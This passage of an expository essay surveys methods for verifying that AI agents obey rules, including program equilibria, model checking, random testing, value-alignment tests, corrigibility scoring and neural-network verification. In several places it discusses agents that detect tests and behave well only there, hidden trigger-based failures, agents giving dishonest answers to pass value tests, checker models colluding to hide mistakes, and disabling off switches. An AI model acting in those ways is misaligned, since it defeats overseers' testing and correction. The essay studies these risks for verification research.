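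The same exchange turns two cooperating FairBots into two defecting CupodBots. CupodBot's rule, "Cooperate unless I can prove that you'll defect", does worse than FairBot's both against FairBot and against a copy of itself, even though it sounds more generous. An agent's default action when it finds no proof can therefore matter a great deal, even between agents that know each other's code completely.

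### Agents that try to outguess each other

Proofs about a single definite action do not help in some games. Suppose one robot wants to go to the same depot as a second robot, which wants to avoid it. If either robot could predict the other's choice, the other would want to choose differently. Together they act like the contrary agent from the beginning of the section, with each robot responsible for half of its behaviour.

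*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with this by allowing predictions to be random. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability above p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias towards yes or no.

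Suppose the contrary agent asks the oracle whether the agent will open the safe with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the agent opens the safe half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random, so none of its answers is wrong. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

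Agents that consult the same reflective oracle and maximise their expected score reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own choice. In the depot game, both choose at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect, so they don't achieve the cooperation that FairBots do, even though they can predict each other well. Each defects because it treats the other's choice as fixed, whereas a FairBot's opponent can gain by being provably cooperative.

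No program can act as a reflective oracle, because the oracle has to answer even about programs that never finish. That makes it a poor model of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that such agents have to use models small enough to fit inside that world. Still, the oracle shows that two agents can model each other without an endless regress if neither requires a definite prediction.

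### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. To test how well they do this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying only on names like "TitForTat". Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

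88% accuracy is well below what FairBot requires, although newer models would probably do better. The task is much easier than checking conformity, because anyone can find the correct answer by running the program for ten rounds.

In another experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, they could read the opponent's latest program and rewrite their own. Some were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive players wrote programs with feints and attempts at exploitation, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. The honest players relied heavily on countermeasures. This is some evidence that readable code makes deception less profitable, though the experiment used only one model and ten runs for each pairing.

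Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues model partial knowledge by giving each program a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. A cautious version of FairBot cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative have a large enough total probability. Unlike FairBot, it can lose to a defector that looks like a cooperator. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving programs more information about each other led to more cooperation.

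They also proved that information doesn't help if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. In that case, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which means mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, an agent that knows another only through tests can't hold it to any behavior outside those tests, unless the other agent is unable to tell a test from the real situation.

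Cooperation between agents isn't always good for the people who use them. Developers sometimes have one AI system check another's work, but two systems that can verify each other's willingness to cooperate could agree to hide mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should control how much these systems can learn about each other.

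## Checking a limited number of steps or cases

People can check what an agent does over the next hundred steps or on a few thousand test cases, even if nobody can prove that it conforms on every input forever. Such checks reveal real faults, but how much we can infer from them about unchecked steps and cases depends on the method.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) surveys the method, which Biere and others introduced in 1999. The checker unrolls the program by writing out k copies of its loop, one after another, and turns the claim "some step breaks the rule" into a logical formula. A solver program then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

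Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the warehouse program, so that it ships an order when stock is at least 9 instead of at least 10. Let s₀ be the starting stock, oᵢ the i-th order and sᵢ the stock after step i. For six steps, the formula combines these conditions:

- s₀ = 50.
- Each order oᵢ is a whole number from 0 to 10.
- At each step, either sᵢ₋₁ ≥ 9 and sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ − oᵢ, or sᵢ₋₁ < 9 and sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + 20.
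- At least one of s₁, ..., s₆ is below 0.

With five steps, no values satisfy the formula, because five orders can use up at most 50 units. With six steps, the solver can return the orders 10, 10, 10, 10, 1, 10. Stock falls from 50 to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 9, and then the program ships 10 units and leaves stock at −1. The programmer can replay these orders to see the fault.

A computer could easily try all 1,771,561 sequences of six orders. There are about 3 × 10^62 sequences of sixty orders, but the formula for sixty steps is only about ten times as long as the one for six. A solver can often rule out huge numbers of sequences at once, for instance by deriving that stock can fall below zero only from exactly 9, though it can still take exponential time in the worst case. In 2003, Biere and colleagues reported that the method usually beat older ones for up to 60 to 80 steps.

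*The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes a tool for checking C programs. One of its examples is a function that returns the absolute value of a signed 32-bit integer by changing the sign of negative inputs. The tool's solver took about 4 milliseconds to find the one input that breaks the function, −2,147,483,648. The function fails because the correct answer is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

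If the checker finds no violation, the program may still break the rule at step k + 1. In another of their examples, a check that follows a loop once finds nothing, but one that follows it twice finds a bug. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to a similar tool, therefore lists three possible results: "false" if the tool finds a violation, "true" if every run ends within the bound without one, and "unknown" otherwise. By this standard, the result for Antihydra is still "unknown" after 275 billion rounds.

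For a system with finitely many states, a deep enough check is a full proof. *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, by Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, defines the completeness threshold as a number of steps such that, if no violation exists up to that length, none exists at all. The correct warehouse program can only have between 0 and 50 units in stock and can reach each of these levels within five steps, so a clean check to depth 5 proves that it conforms. The faulty program takes at least six steps to reach −1. For larger systems, such as the earlier computer with one megabit of memory, the threshold can be far too large to use.

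### Extending the check to every step

Induction can extend a bounded check to every depth. For the correct warehouse program, the solver confirms that stock starts at zero or above and that no single step can take it from zero or above to below zero. This gives the earlier proof that stock never falls below zero, using only one copy of the loop. For the faulty program, the solver finds that the second condition fails with a stock of 9 and an order of 10.

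The single-step check covers every stock level that obeys the rule, including levels the program can never reach, so a program that conforms can still fail it. Suppose the faulty program's customers always order exactly 10 units. Stock is then always a multiple of 10, so it is never 9 and never falls below zero, but the solver still reports the step from 9 to −1.

One remedy is k-induction, which assumes that the rule has held for k states in a row. Suppose the rule for this warehouse is that stock stays between 0 and 50. For stock to fall to −1, it would have to be 9 just before, and 19, 29, 39 and 49 before that. Before 49 it would have to be 59, which breaks the rule. So six good stock levels in a row cannot lead to a bad one, and since the first six levels are good, all later ones are too.

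If customers may also order nothing, a larger k doesn't help, because stock could stay at 9 for any number of steps before an order of 10 arrived. The programmer has to supply an extra invariant that every step preserves and that rules out 9, such as "stock is a multiple of 10". *Generative AI Augmented Induction-based Formal Verification* (2024) describes the same obstacle and remedy. Finding a suitable invariant can be the hardest part of the proof.

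Adding induction to an existing checker can be easy. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) describes an "almost trivial" change to Kroening and colleagues' tool that handles car software with a single endless main loop, as the warehouse program has. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) combines induction with a check of whether the program always stops within k steps, in which case the bounded check is already a proof.

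### What random tests can establish

Often nobody can turn the agent and its rule into a formula that a solver can handle, but a tester can still run the agent on randomly chosen cases. If the agent fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if the agent passes all 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%.

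After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, however large or complicated the agent is. This makes testing attractive for language models, but very low failure rates take many tests to establish. Yao expects society to demand a rate of one in a billion, which would take about three billion tests without a failure.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Of the 1,771,561 possible sequences of six orders, only 715, or about one in 2,500, push the faulty program's stock below zero. A test of 3,000 random sequences of this length has a 30% chance of including none of them. Longer sequences would expose the fault more often, because stock keeps returning to around 9. For the absolute-value function, 3,000 random inputs have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including the bad input, which the solver found in milliseconds.

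The estimate also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tester copies orders from a quiet month when no order exceeded 9 units, even a billion tests won't reveal the warehouse fault. In the next busy month, the failure rate could be far above 0.1%.

Someone may also have hidden a failure on purpose. An agent could open the safe only when a message contains a particular 20-digit code, which random messages would almost never contain. This is an instance of Agarwal's statistical barrier. An agent that can recognise tests could behave well in all of them and badly everywhere else, so the tests would put no limit on its failure rate in real use.

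### Testing values with a few questions

Random tests don't assume anything about how the agent chooses its actions. With stronger assumptions, a few answers can reveal what the agent would do in untested situations. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) sets out to design a test of an agent's values, similar to a driving test. It defines an agent as exactly aligned with a person if the agent's policy is optimal under the person's reward function.

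They assume that the agent is rational, meaning it always picks actions that maximise its expected total reward under some reward function. They also assume that the agent's reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same known features, such as the colours of squares on a grid, so the two rewards can differ only in their weights.

For each situation, we can compare an action that is best for the person with one that is worse. The two actions lead to different expected totals of each feature, and the agent agrees with the person about them if

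(agent's weights) · (features after the best action − features after the worse one) > 0

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results. Brown and colleagues proved that if the agent's weights satisfy every such inequality, every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the person. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the test can leave them out. The inequalities have to be strict because an agent whose weights are all zero doesn't care what happens, and could do anything.

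In one example, a robot crosses an island on a grid. The person gives 50 points for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot here. The tester asks whether it would rather go to the goal than visit more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to blue ones. If its answers match the person's, it will act optimally everywhere on the island.

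Brown and colleagues also tested this approach on random grids with agents with the wrong values. Tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes. Misaligned agents sometimes passed tests based only on which action they would take in certain squares. Such tests can never give certainty, because an agent that acts at random may pick good actions every time the tester checks.

The researchers then used a driving simulator, with a simulated person who compared pairs of drives. About half the reward functions they tested were aligned, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The best tests were right every time, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot, the researchers used their own preferences instead, and the best accuracy was 72%. They had no certain answers to compare with in the pilot, so they counted a reward function as aligned if the best drive under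 it looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this ignores situations a reasonable driver would rarely get into.

They also proved that two questions can be enough for infinitely many environments with the same states and rewards. The method resembles the earlier one for finding the utility of a late parcel. Suppose the person rates a state at 0.7, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In one specially built environment, the agent can stay in that state forever or accept a 65% chance of the best state and a 35% chance of the worst. In another, the gamble offers a 75% chance of the best state. If the agent stays in the first environment and gambles in the second, its own rating must be between 0.65 and 0.75. But each "question" asks for the agent's choice in every state, so with a million states the tester needs about two million answers. (An agent that values all states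 equally could also pass by luck, which the proof overlooks.)

These tests are efficient because of their assumptions. If the agent also cares about a feature that isn't on the list, such as whether anyone is watching, its answers may not reveal this. The tests also rely on the agent reporting its preferences honestly, and an agent that wants to be deployed has a reason to give whatever answers will pass. They are therefore more convincing for a simple robot whose reward function engineers can read than for a language model that can work out what the tester wants to hear.

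### How much communication agreement requires

Brown and colleagues consider one person and one agent. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each objective are within ε of each other.

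Nayebi proved that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should choose a small set. The formula supports this only if the number of objectives is astronomically large. For one person, one AI, a million objectives and ε = 0.01, it gives about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes, times an unspecified constant. Nayebi reaches intractable amounts by supposing there could be a separate objective for every state of the world. The agents in this model all use the same scoring functions and disagree only about the facts, so we need a further argument to turn the theorem into a limit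 on agreeing about values.

Nayebi proved a stronger result for methods that build a shared set of beliefs through messages that each change beliefs only gradually. For these methods, the minimum also grows in proportion to the number of states, D. Agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, can do much worse. If their beliefs differ only about a state with probability e^(−D), they need at least about e^D samples, which is about 3 × 10^43 for a hundred states.

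Random tests have the same difficulty, since finding an event of probability p takes about 1/p tries. The number of tries is so large here because Nayebi made the state that rare, which one could also do in a world with only two states. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are many states. That goes too far, because an agent may behave well in the states that testers miss. But Nayebi is right to advise concentrating tests on the situations where failure would be most dangerous.

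### Agents that accept correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a small set of values for a corrigible agent, which is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent adds up five scores, with decreasing weights, for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task.

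Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score is between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without waiting for approval, its waiting score falls from 1 to −1, so it loses 14 points. It could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for side effects and 2 for the task, a total of 13. So waiting always scores higher, however valuable the task is.

Real agents would have to learn these scores and would make mistakes. Nayebi limits the chance of a violation over T rounds to an error term multiplied by 1 + 1/g + 1/g² + ... + 1/g^(T−1), where g is the discount factor. With g = 0.9, this sum is about 17 for ten rounds and about 340,000 for a hundred. The limit grows only linearly with the errors, as Nayebi emphasises in a summary of both papers, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. But it grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so for long runs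 it is useful only if the errors are tiny.

A reader of the summary objected that an agent with ranked priorities would think only about the top priority unless it was certain how its actions would affect that priority. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores depend only on the next step, so the agent doesn't need to predict the distant future. The reader accepted this for the mathematical model, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that is short-sighted in the right way.

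Somebody might also modify the agent. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof works like the one with HaltHarm.

The question is decidable if we ask only about a limited number of steps. Nayebi also states that a fast randomised test can determine whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. But the test in the proof runs the agent repeatedly and classifies it as safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4, so an agent that disables its off switch in a tenth of runs would usually pass.

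No fast test can do what Nayebi states unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The earlier puzzle with 50 switches and 200 rules shows why. If the environment sets the switches at random, and the agent disables its off switch whenever all the rules are satisfied, then the probability of a violation is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the test would solve the puzzle. Random tests can quickly give a weaker guarantee. For example, if 3,000 random runs of a thousand steps each contain no violations, we can be 95% confident that the agent violates corrigibility in fewer than about 0.1% of runs of that length.

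### Stress tests of written specifications

Nayebi's scores have mathematical definitions, but the specifications that AI companies publish are in prose, so testers have to look for problems case by case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drawing 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, they had AI models write a request that no answer could meet while fully satisfying both values, plus two versions in which the user leans towards one of them. One request was for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

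This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

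Not all of these 70,000 cases show a flaw in a specification, since the companies train their models differently and may want different answers. The researchers therefore looked separately at five models that OpenAI trains to follow its Model Spec. Three AI judges read the whole document and decided by majority whether each answer complied. In a random sample of scenarios, all five models failed to comply in 1.1% of cases. This rose to 5.1% in scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly with each other, and to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

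If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues examined examples and found direct contradictions, but they don't say how many. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid giving dangerous help. When information has both legitimate and harmful uses, a model can break one principle by answering and the other by refusing. The failure of all five models only suggests that no answer complies, because the models may share a fault from training or the judges may be wrong.

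In other cases the document was too vague. Two models gave opposite advice on whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the judges found that both had failed to take an objective point of view. But it's unclear what an objective view of that question would be. Some rules were also too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused and the judges passed them all, though only some had suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

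The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on between 68% and 77% of 5,000 answers. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the answer provided one. One judge passed the answer because it said nothing false, and another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

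A search like this can find conflicts but can't show that none remain. The 150,000 pairs are under 3% of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs of values, and some conflicts may appear only when three or more values are involved.

### Vague wording and hard computation

A specification may fail to settle a case because its wording is vague or because its consequences are hard to compute. To tell which, we can imagine two careful readers with unlimited time and computing power. The problem is the wording if they would still disagree about the verdict, and computation if they would agree but nobody can work out the answer in practice.

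The judges disagree about the science curriculum because the wording leaves unclear whether leaving out facts counts as inaccuracy. OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence, whereas a faster computer wouldn't help. By contrast, everyone understands what "never open the safe" requires of an agent that runs the Antihydra loop, but nobody knows whether the agent conforms. Someone has to find a proof, or the designers have to choose another agent.

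Many rules are unclear and also require predictions about consequences. Even if a company defined "harm" exactly, a model would still have to predict whether its answer would cause any. Biere and colleagues point out that writing a rule in a formal language helps expose ambiguities, but that nobody can know whether the formal version fully captures what the rule's author meant.

Contradictions can also come from either source. If the rules are exact, a bounded model checker can look for contradictions between them. Suppose the warehouse must never let stock fall below zero or refuse an order, and it restocks only after refusing one. Five orders of 10 followed by an order of 1 make it impossible to obey both rules, and the checker would find this at depth 6. But suppose an agent must never open the safe, and must also run the Antihydra loop and open the safe if c reaches −1. Both rules are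 exact, but nobody knows whether they conflict because nobody knows whether c ever reaches −1.

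## Proving conformity by over-approximation or by design

A bounded check is exact for the steps it covers but leaves later steps unchecked. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, covers every step but describes the program only roughly. Cousot (2000) explains that no method can compute everything an arbitrary program might do, so people design an approximation of its behaviour and check the specification against that.

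### Computing with ranges

The approximation is safe to rely on only if it is an over-approximation, meaning that it covers everything the program can do and possibly more. Interval analysis, one of the simplest kinds, replaces each number in a program with a range of possible values. The analyser repeatedly works out where one step could lead from anywhere in the current range and widens the range to include the results, until the range stops changing.

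In the warehouse program, stock starts at exactly 50. An order can be anything from 0 to 10, so after one step stock is between 40 and 50.

| Round | Range before | After shipping | After refusing | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 50 | 40 to 50 | Can't happen | 40 to 50 |
| 2 | 40 to 50 | 30 to 50 | Can't happen | 30 to 50 |
| 3 | 30 to 50 | 20 to 50 | Can't happen | 20 to 50 |
| 4 | 20 to 50 | 10 to 50 | Can't happen | 10 to 50 |
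| 5 | 10 to 50 | 0 to 50 | Can't happen | 0 to 50 |
| 6 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 20 to 29 | 0 to 50 |

In round 6, the program can refuse an order for the first time, because stock may now be below 10. Adding 20 units then gives a level between 20 and 29, which is already in the range. Since this round leaves the range unchanged, every later round will too. Stock therefore stays between 0 and 50 forever, which proves the rule. The analyser has also found the invariant by itself, whereas a proof by induction may need a programmer to supply one.

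### False alarms

If the warehouse started with 5 million units, the same analysis would take about 500,000 rounds, and for some programs the range never stops growing. Analysers therefore often use a shortcut called widening, which sets a bound to infinity as soon as it changes.

Here the lower bound moves from 50 to 40 in the first round, so the analyser widens it to minus infinity. In the next round, shipping leads to a level between 0 and 50, because the program ships only if it has at least 10 units. But the restocking branch handles every level below 10, which now includes all negative levels. Adding 20 to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, so the new range is again "anything up to 50". The analysis stops there and warns that stock may fall below zero. This is a false alarm, because the negative levels come only from the widening. More rounds without widening often remove such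 false alarms, but here they all give the same range.

The proof works again if the jump stops at 0, a number the analyser can take from the rule. The lower bound then falls from 40 to 0, and the next round confirms that the range from 0 to 50 is stable. Stopping at 0 doesn't assume what we want to prove, because that round could have failed. It does fail for the faulty program, which ships an order when stock is at least 9. The round produces −1, so the lower bound jumps to minus infinity, and this time the alarm is correct.

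Other false alarms arise because a range leaves out information. For example, the faulty program satisfies the rule if customers always order 10 units, but the range from 0 to 50 includes 9, so interval analysis raises an alarm. An analyser that also tracks remainders after division by 10 can rule out 9 and prove the rule.

Rice's theorem implies that no sound analyser that always finishes can avoid every false alarm, however many such refinements we add. Agarwal describes abstract interpretation as deliberately giving up completeness for speed. This can work well for a particular kind of program. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser that the Cousots and colleagues built for flight-control software, proved without any false alarms that 132,000 lines of code for the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors such as division by zero.

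### How ranges pass through a neural network

Neural networks have no loops within a single run, so an analyser can pass a range through the layers one by one. In 2018 Timon Gehr and colleagues did this for image classifiers with an analyser called AI². *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats a small example of theirs, in which a unit computes 2x − y for x between 0 and 2 and y between 1 and 3. With plain ranges, the result is between −3 and 3.

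But the two inputs are related:

x = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b

y = 2 + 0.5a + 0.5c

where a, b and c can each be anything from −1 to 1. A higher a raises both x and y, so x can't be at its lowest while y is at its highest. Substituting these formulas gives 2x − y = 0.5a + b − 0.5c, which is between −2 and 2. A set of points described by formulas like these is a zonotope. It gives tighter bounds than plain ranges because it records which numbers move together.

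As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, weighted sums turn a zonotope into another zonotope, but a ReLU may force the analyser to approximate. If a ReLU's input s can range from −2 to 2, its graph bends at 0, which a zonotope can't follow. The analyser can instead record that the output lies between s/2 and s/2 + 1. These bounds hold for every s in the range, but they also allow negative outputs, down to −1, which a ReLU never produces.

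Such errors grow from layer to layer, and plain ranges can grow even without ReLUs. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives back a and b. If a and b are between −1 and 1, their computed ranges after both layers are −2 to 2, because plain ranges don't record how the two intermediate results are related. After ten such pairs of layers, a and b are unchanged, but their computed ranges are −1,024 to 1,024.

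In language models, the bounds can become useless as early as the first layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether findings about attention in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still hold when a layer's inputs change slightly. In the first layer, plain ranges certified 8.5% of cases. CROWN, which bounds each unit between straight lines and usually does better than plain ranges on small models, certified 0.2%. The paper's own method, which uses more elaborate shapes, certified 47.9% of cases in the second layer under even smaller changes.

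A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the problem into cases. If it treats positive and negative s separately, the ReLU is a straight line in each case and there is no error. Enough splitting settles any question about linear bounds on a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases.

### What network verifiers proved in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers did on 3,373 questions in the main part of the annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, settled 3,164 of them, either by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds but never splits, proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winner.

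| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | Same verdict for similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft warnings | 13,000 | Suitable advice in a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
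| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft networks are the 45 that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017, when one proof took 50 hours. Three tools have now settled all 186 questions about them, each within a 116-second limit. Other questions in the contest were whether a larger input always leads to a larger output, and whether a network's settings for a power grid stay close to the grid's limits.

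A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16 but were much harder to verify, partly because the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy questions, while some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Eight of the thirteen lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including the winner, which was penalized once. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, far more than any other tool. But it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer benchmark contains hardly any false properties that would expose a mistake. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having verifiers supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

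### From bounds on outputs to values

Most of the properties in the contest have the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the outputs satisfy these inequalities", and most of the boxes are tiny. The sentence filter comes closest to a rule for a chatbot. One version is meant to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can tell them the truth. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Each box is the smallest one that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier had to determine whether the filter classifies every point in the box correctly.

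The proof does not succeed in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Even where it does, it covers only the filter, which has 128 hidden units, and not the language model that produces the numbers. A new wording of the question could also fall outside the box.

Proving that a model acts on a given set of values is much further away. We would need a formula that picks out the acceptable replies in every possible conversation, and nobody has one. We would also need bounds that stay tight in networks far larger than VGG-16. Kimi K2, the language model from the experiment on programs that read each other's code, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many.

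Some researchers hope to find a model's values in its internal workings instead. They train a simpler network to imitate one layer, so that its active units have recognisable meanings, such as "growing a pathogen". In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried to prove that these meanings stay the same when someone replaces words with synonyms. Ladner and Althoff checked one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model. Even after retraining the simpler network for GPT-2 to make it easier to verify, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active units. GPT-2 itself may be the cause, since it changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. But if the meanings change whenever somebody rephrases a request, a proof about them is weak evidence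 about the model's values.

### Languages in which every program halts

Programmers can write a program that is easy to verify, as CSER recommends, instead of analysing a finished one. For example, they can use a language in which every program halts. The number of times a loop repeats must then be fixed before the loop starts, and a procedure may call itself only on a smaller input, such as a shorter list. The compiler can check both restrictions without running the program.

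The warehouse program is meant to run forever, so the compiler would reject it. But its programmer can write a single step in the restricted language that takes the current stock and an order and returns the new stock. A small outer loop then calls this step for each order.

Some computable tasks are impossible in any such language. Suppose the language contained a program Run(p, x) that works out the result of any program p in the language on input x, where all results are numbers. We could then write

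D(p) = Run(p, p) + 1

and give D its own text as input. The result would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible. So a language in which every program halts can't contain its own interpreter, even though that interpreter would always halt.

This makes little difference in practice. We can make any program acceptable by adding a limit of 10^100 steps, which no real computer will ever reach. The limit guarantees that the program halts, but not that it finishes its task.

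Melo and colleagues write that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable. This also requires a limit on input length, because otherwise the system might behave correctly on all but very long inputs.

### Proofs that come with the program

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's rule. The user's computer only has to check the proof. They developed the idea for small programs that run inside an operating system, where a mistake could crash the machine.

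Suppose a supplier sends the warehouse program with the invariant "stock is between 0 and 50". The checker reads the program and works out what has to be true for the invariant to hold:

- The starting stock, 50, is between 0 and 50.
- If stock is between 10 and 50 and an order is between 0 and 10, then stock minus the order is between 0 and 50.
- If stock is between 0 and 9, then stock plus 20 is between 0 and 50.

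The supplier has to include a proof of each statement, and the checker confirms that every line follows from earlier ones. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so checking is fast even if the supplier needed years to find one.

The user doesn't need to trust the supplier either. If somebody changes the 10 in the program to a 9, the second statement must also cover a stock of 9 and an order of 10. That makes the statement false, so no proof of it can pass the check. Similarly, if a neural network verifier supplied proofs, people could rely on its results even if they knew it had bugs.

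### Agents built from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose building agents from a finite list of parts already proved to be aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. Every finite combination is then aligned as well, so designers get infinitely many aligned agents without checking each one. For example, every layer of an ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed amount of work, so a network with any finite number of layers does too.

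Many properties that hold for each part of an agent don't hold for the whole. Suppose one part may reveal the first two digits of a safe's four-digit code, and another may reveal the last two. Each part alone keeps the code secret, but an agent with both can reveal it. Similarly, an agent that calls a model in an endless loop never halts, even if every call does.

One combination that does work is a model with a filter, which Melo and colleagues call a mask. A judge program decides whether the model's output is acceptable. If it isn't, the agent gives a standard reply that the judge is known to accept. As long as the model and the judge always halt, the judge accepts everything the agent outputs, however the model works. In their simplest example, a model should output a probability but sometimes produces a number above 1, so the mask replaces any such number with 1.

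They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge, and that standard replies can make an agent less useful. The mask would also miss the agent that sends the safe's code one digit at a time.

### What these designs give up

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program, but these designs don't need one. The compiler accepts only programs of a certain form, the proof checker accepts only programs with a valid proof, and Melo and colleagues' method produces only agents that conform. Each leaves out some conforming programs, which is consistent with the theorem.

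In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita objects that an agent required to prove its actions safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. If it also modifies itself, it has to stop after every change until somebody has checked the new version. Both restrictions do limit the agent, but how much it loses depends on the rule.

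A program doesn't have to lose any abilities to provably obey the rule "never open the safe". If a program already obeys the rule, even if nobody can prove it, we can add a line that discards every command to open the safe. This doesn't change what the program does, because it never gave that command, but it allows a short proof that the program conforms. So although a proof checker must reject some harmless programs, each of them has a counterpart that does the same things and passes.

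This doesn't work for "eventually answer every request", because there is no command to discard. An argument like the one about D shows that, for any sound proof checker, some agents that answer every request behave differently from every agent the checker accepts. The method also doesn't work for "never harm humans", because nobody can write the line that recognises the harmful commands.

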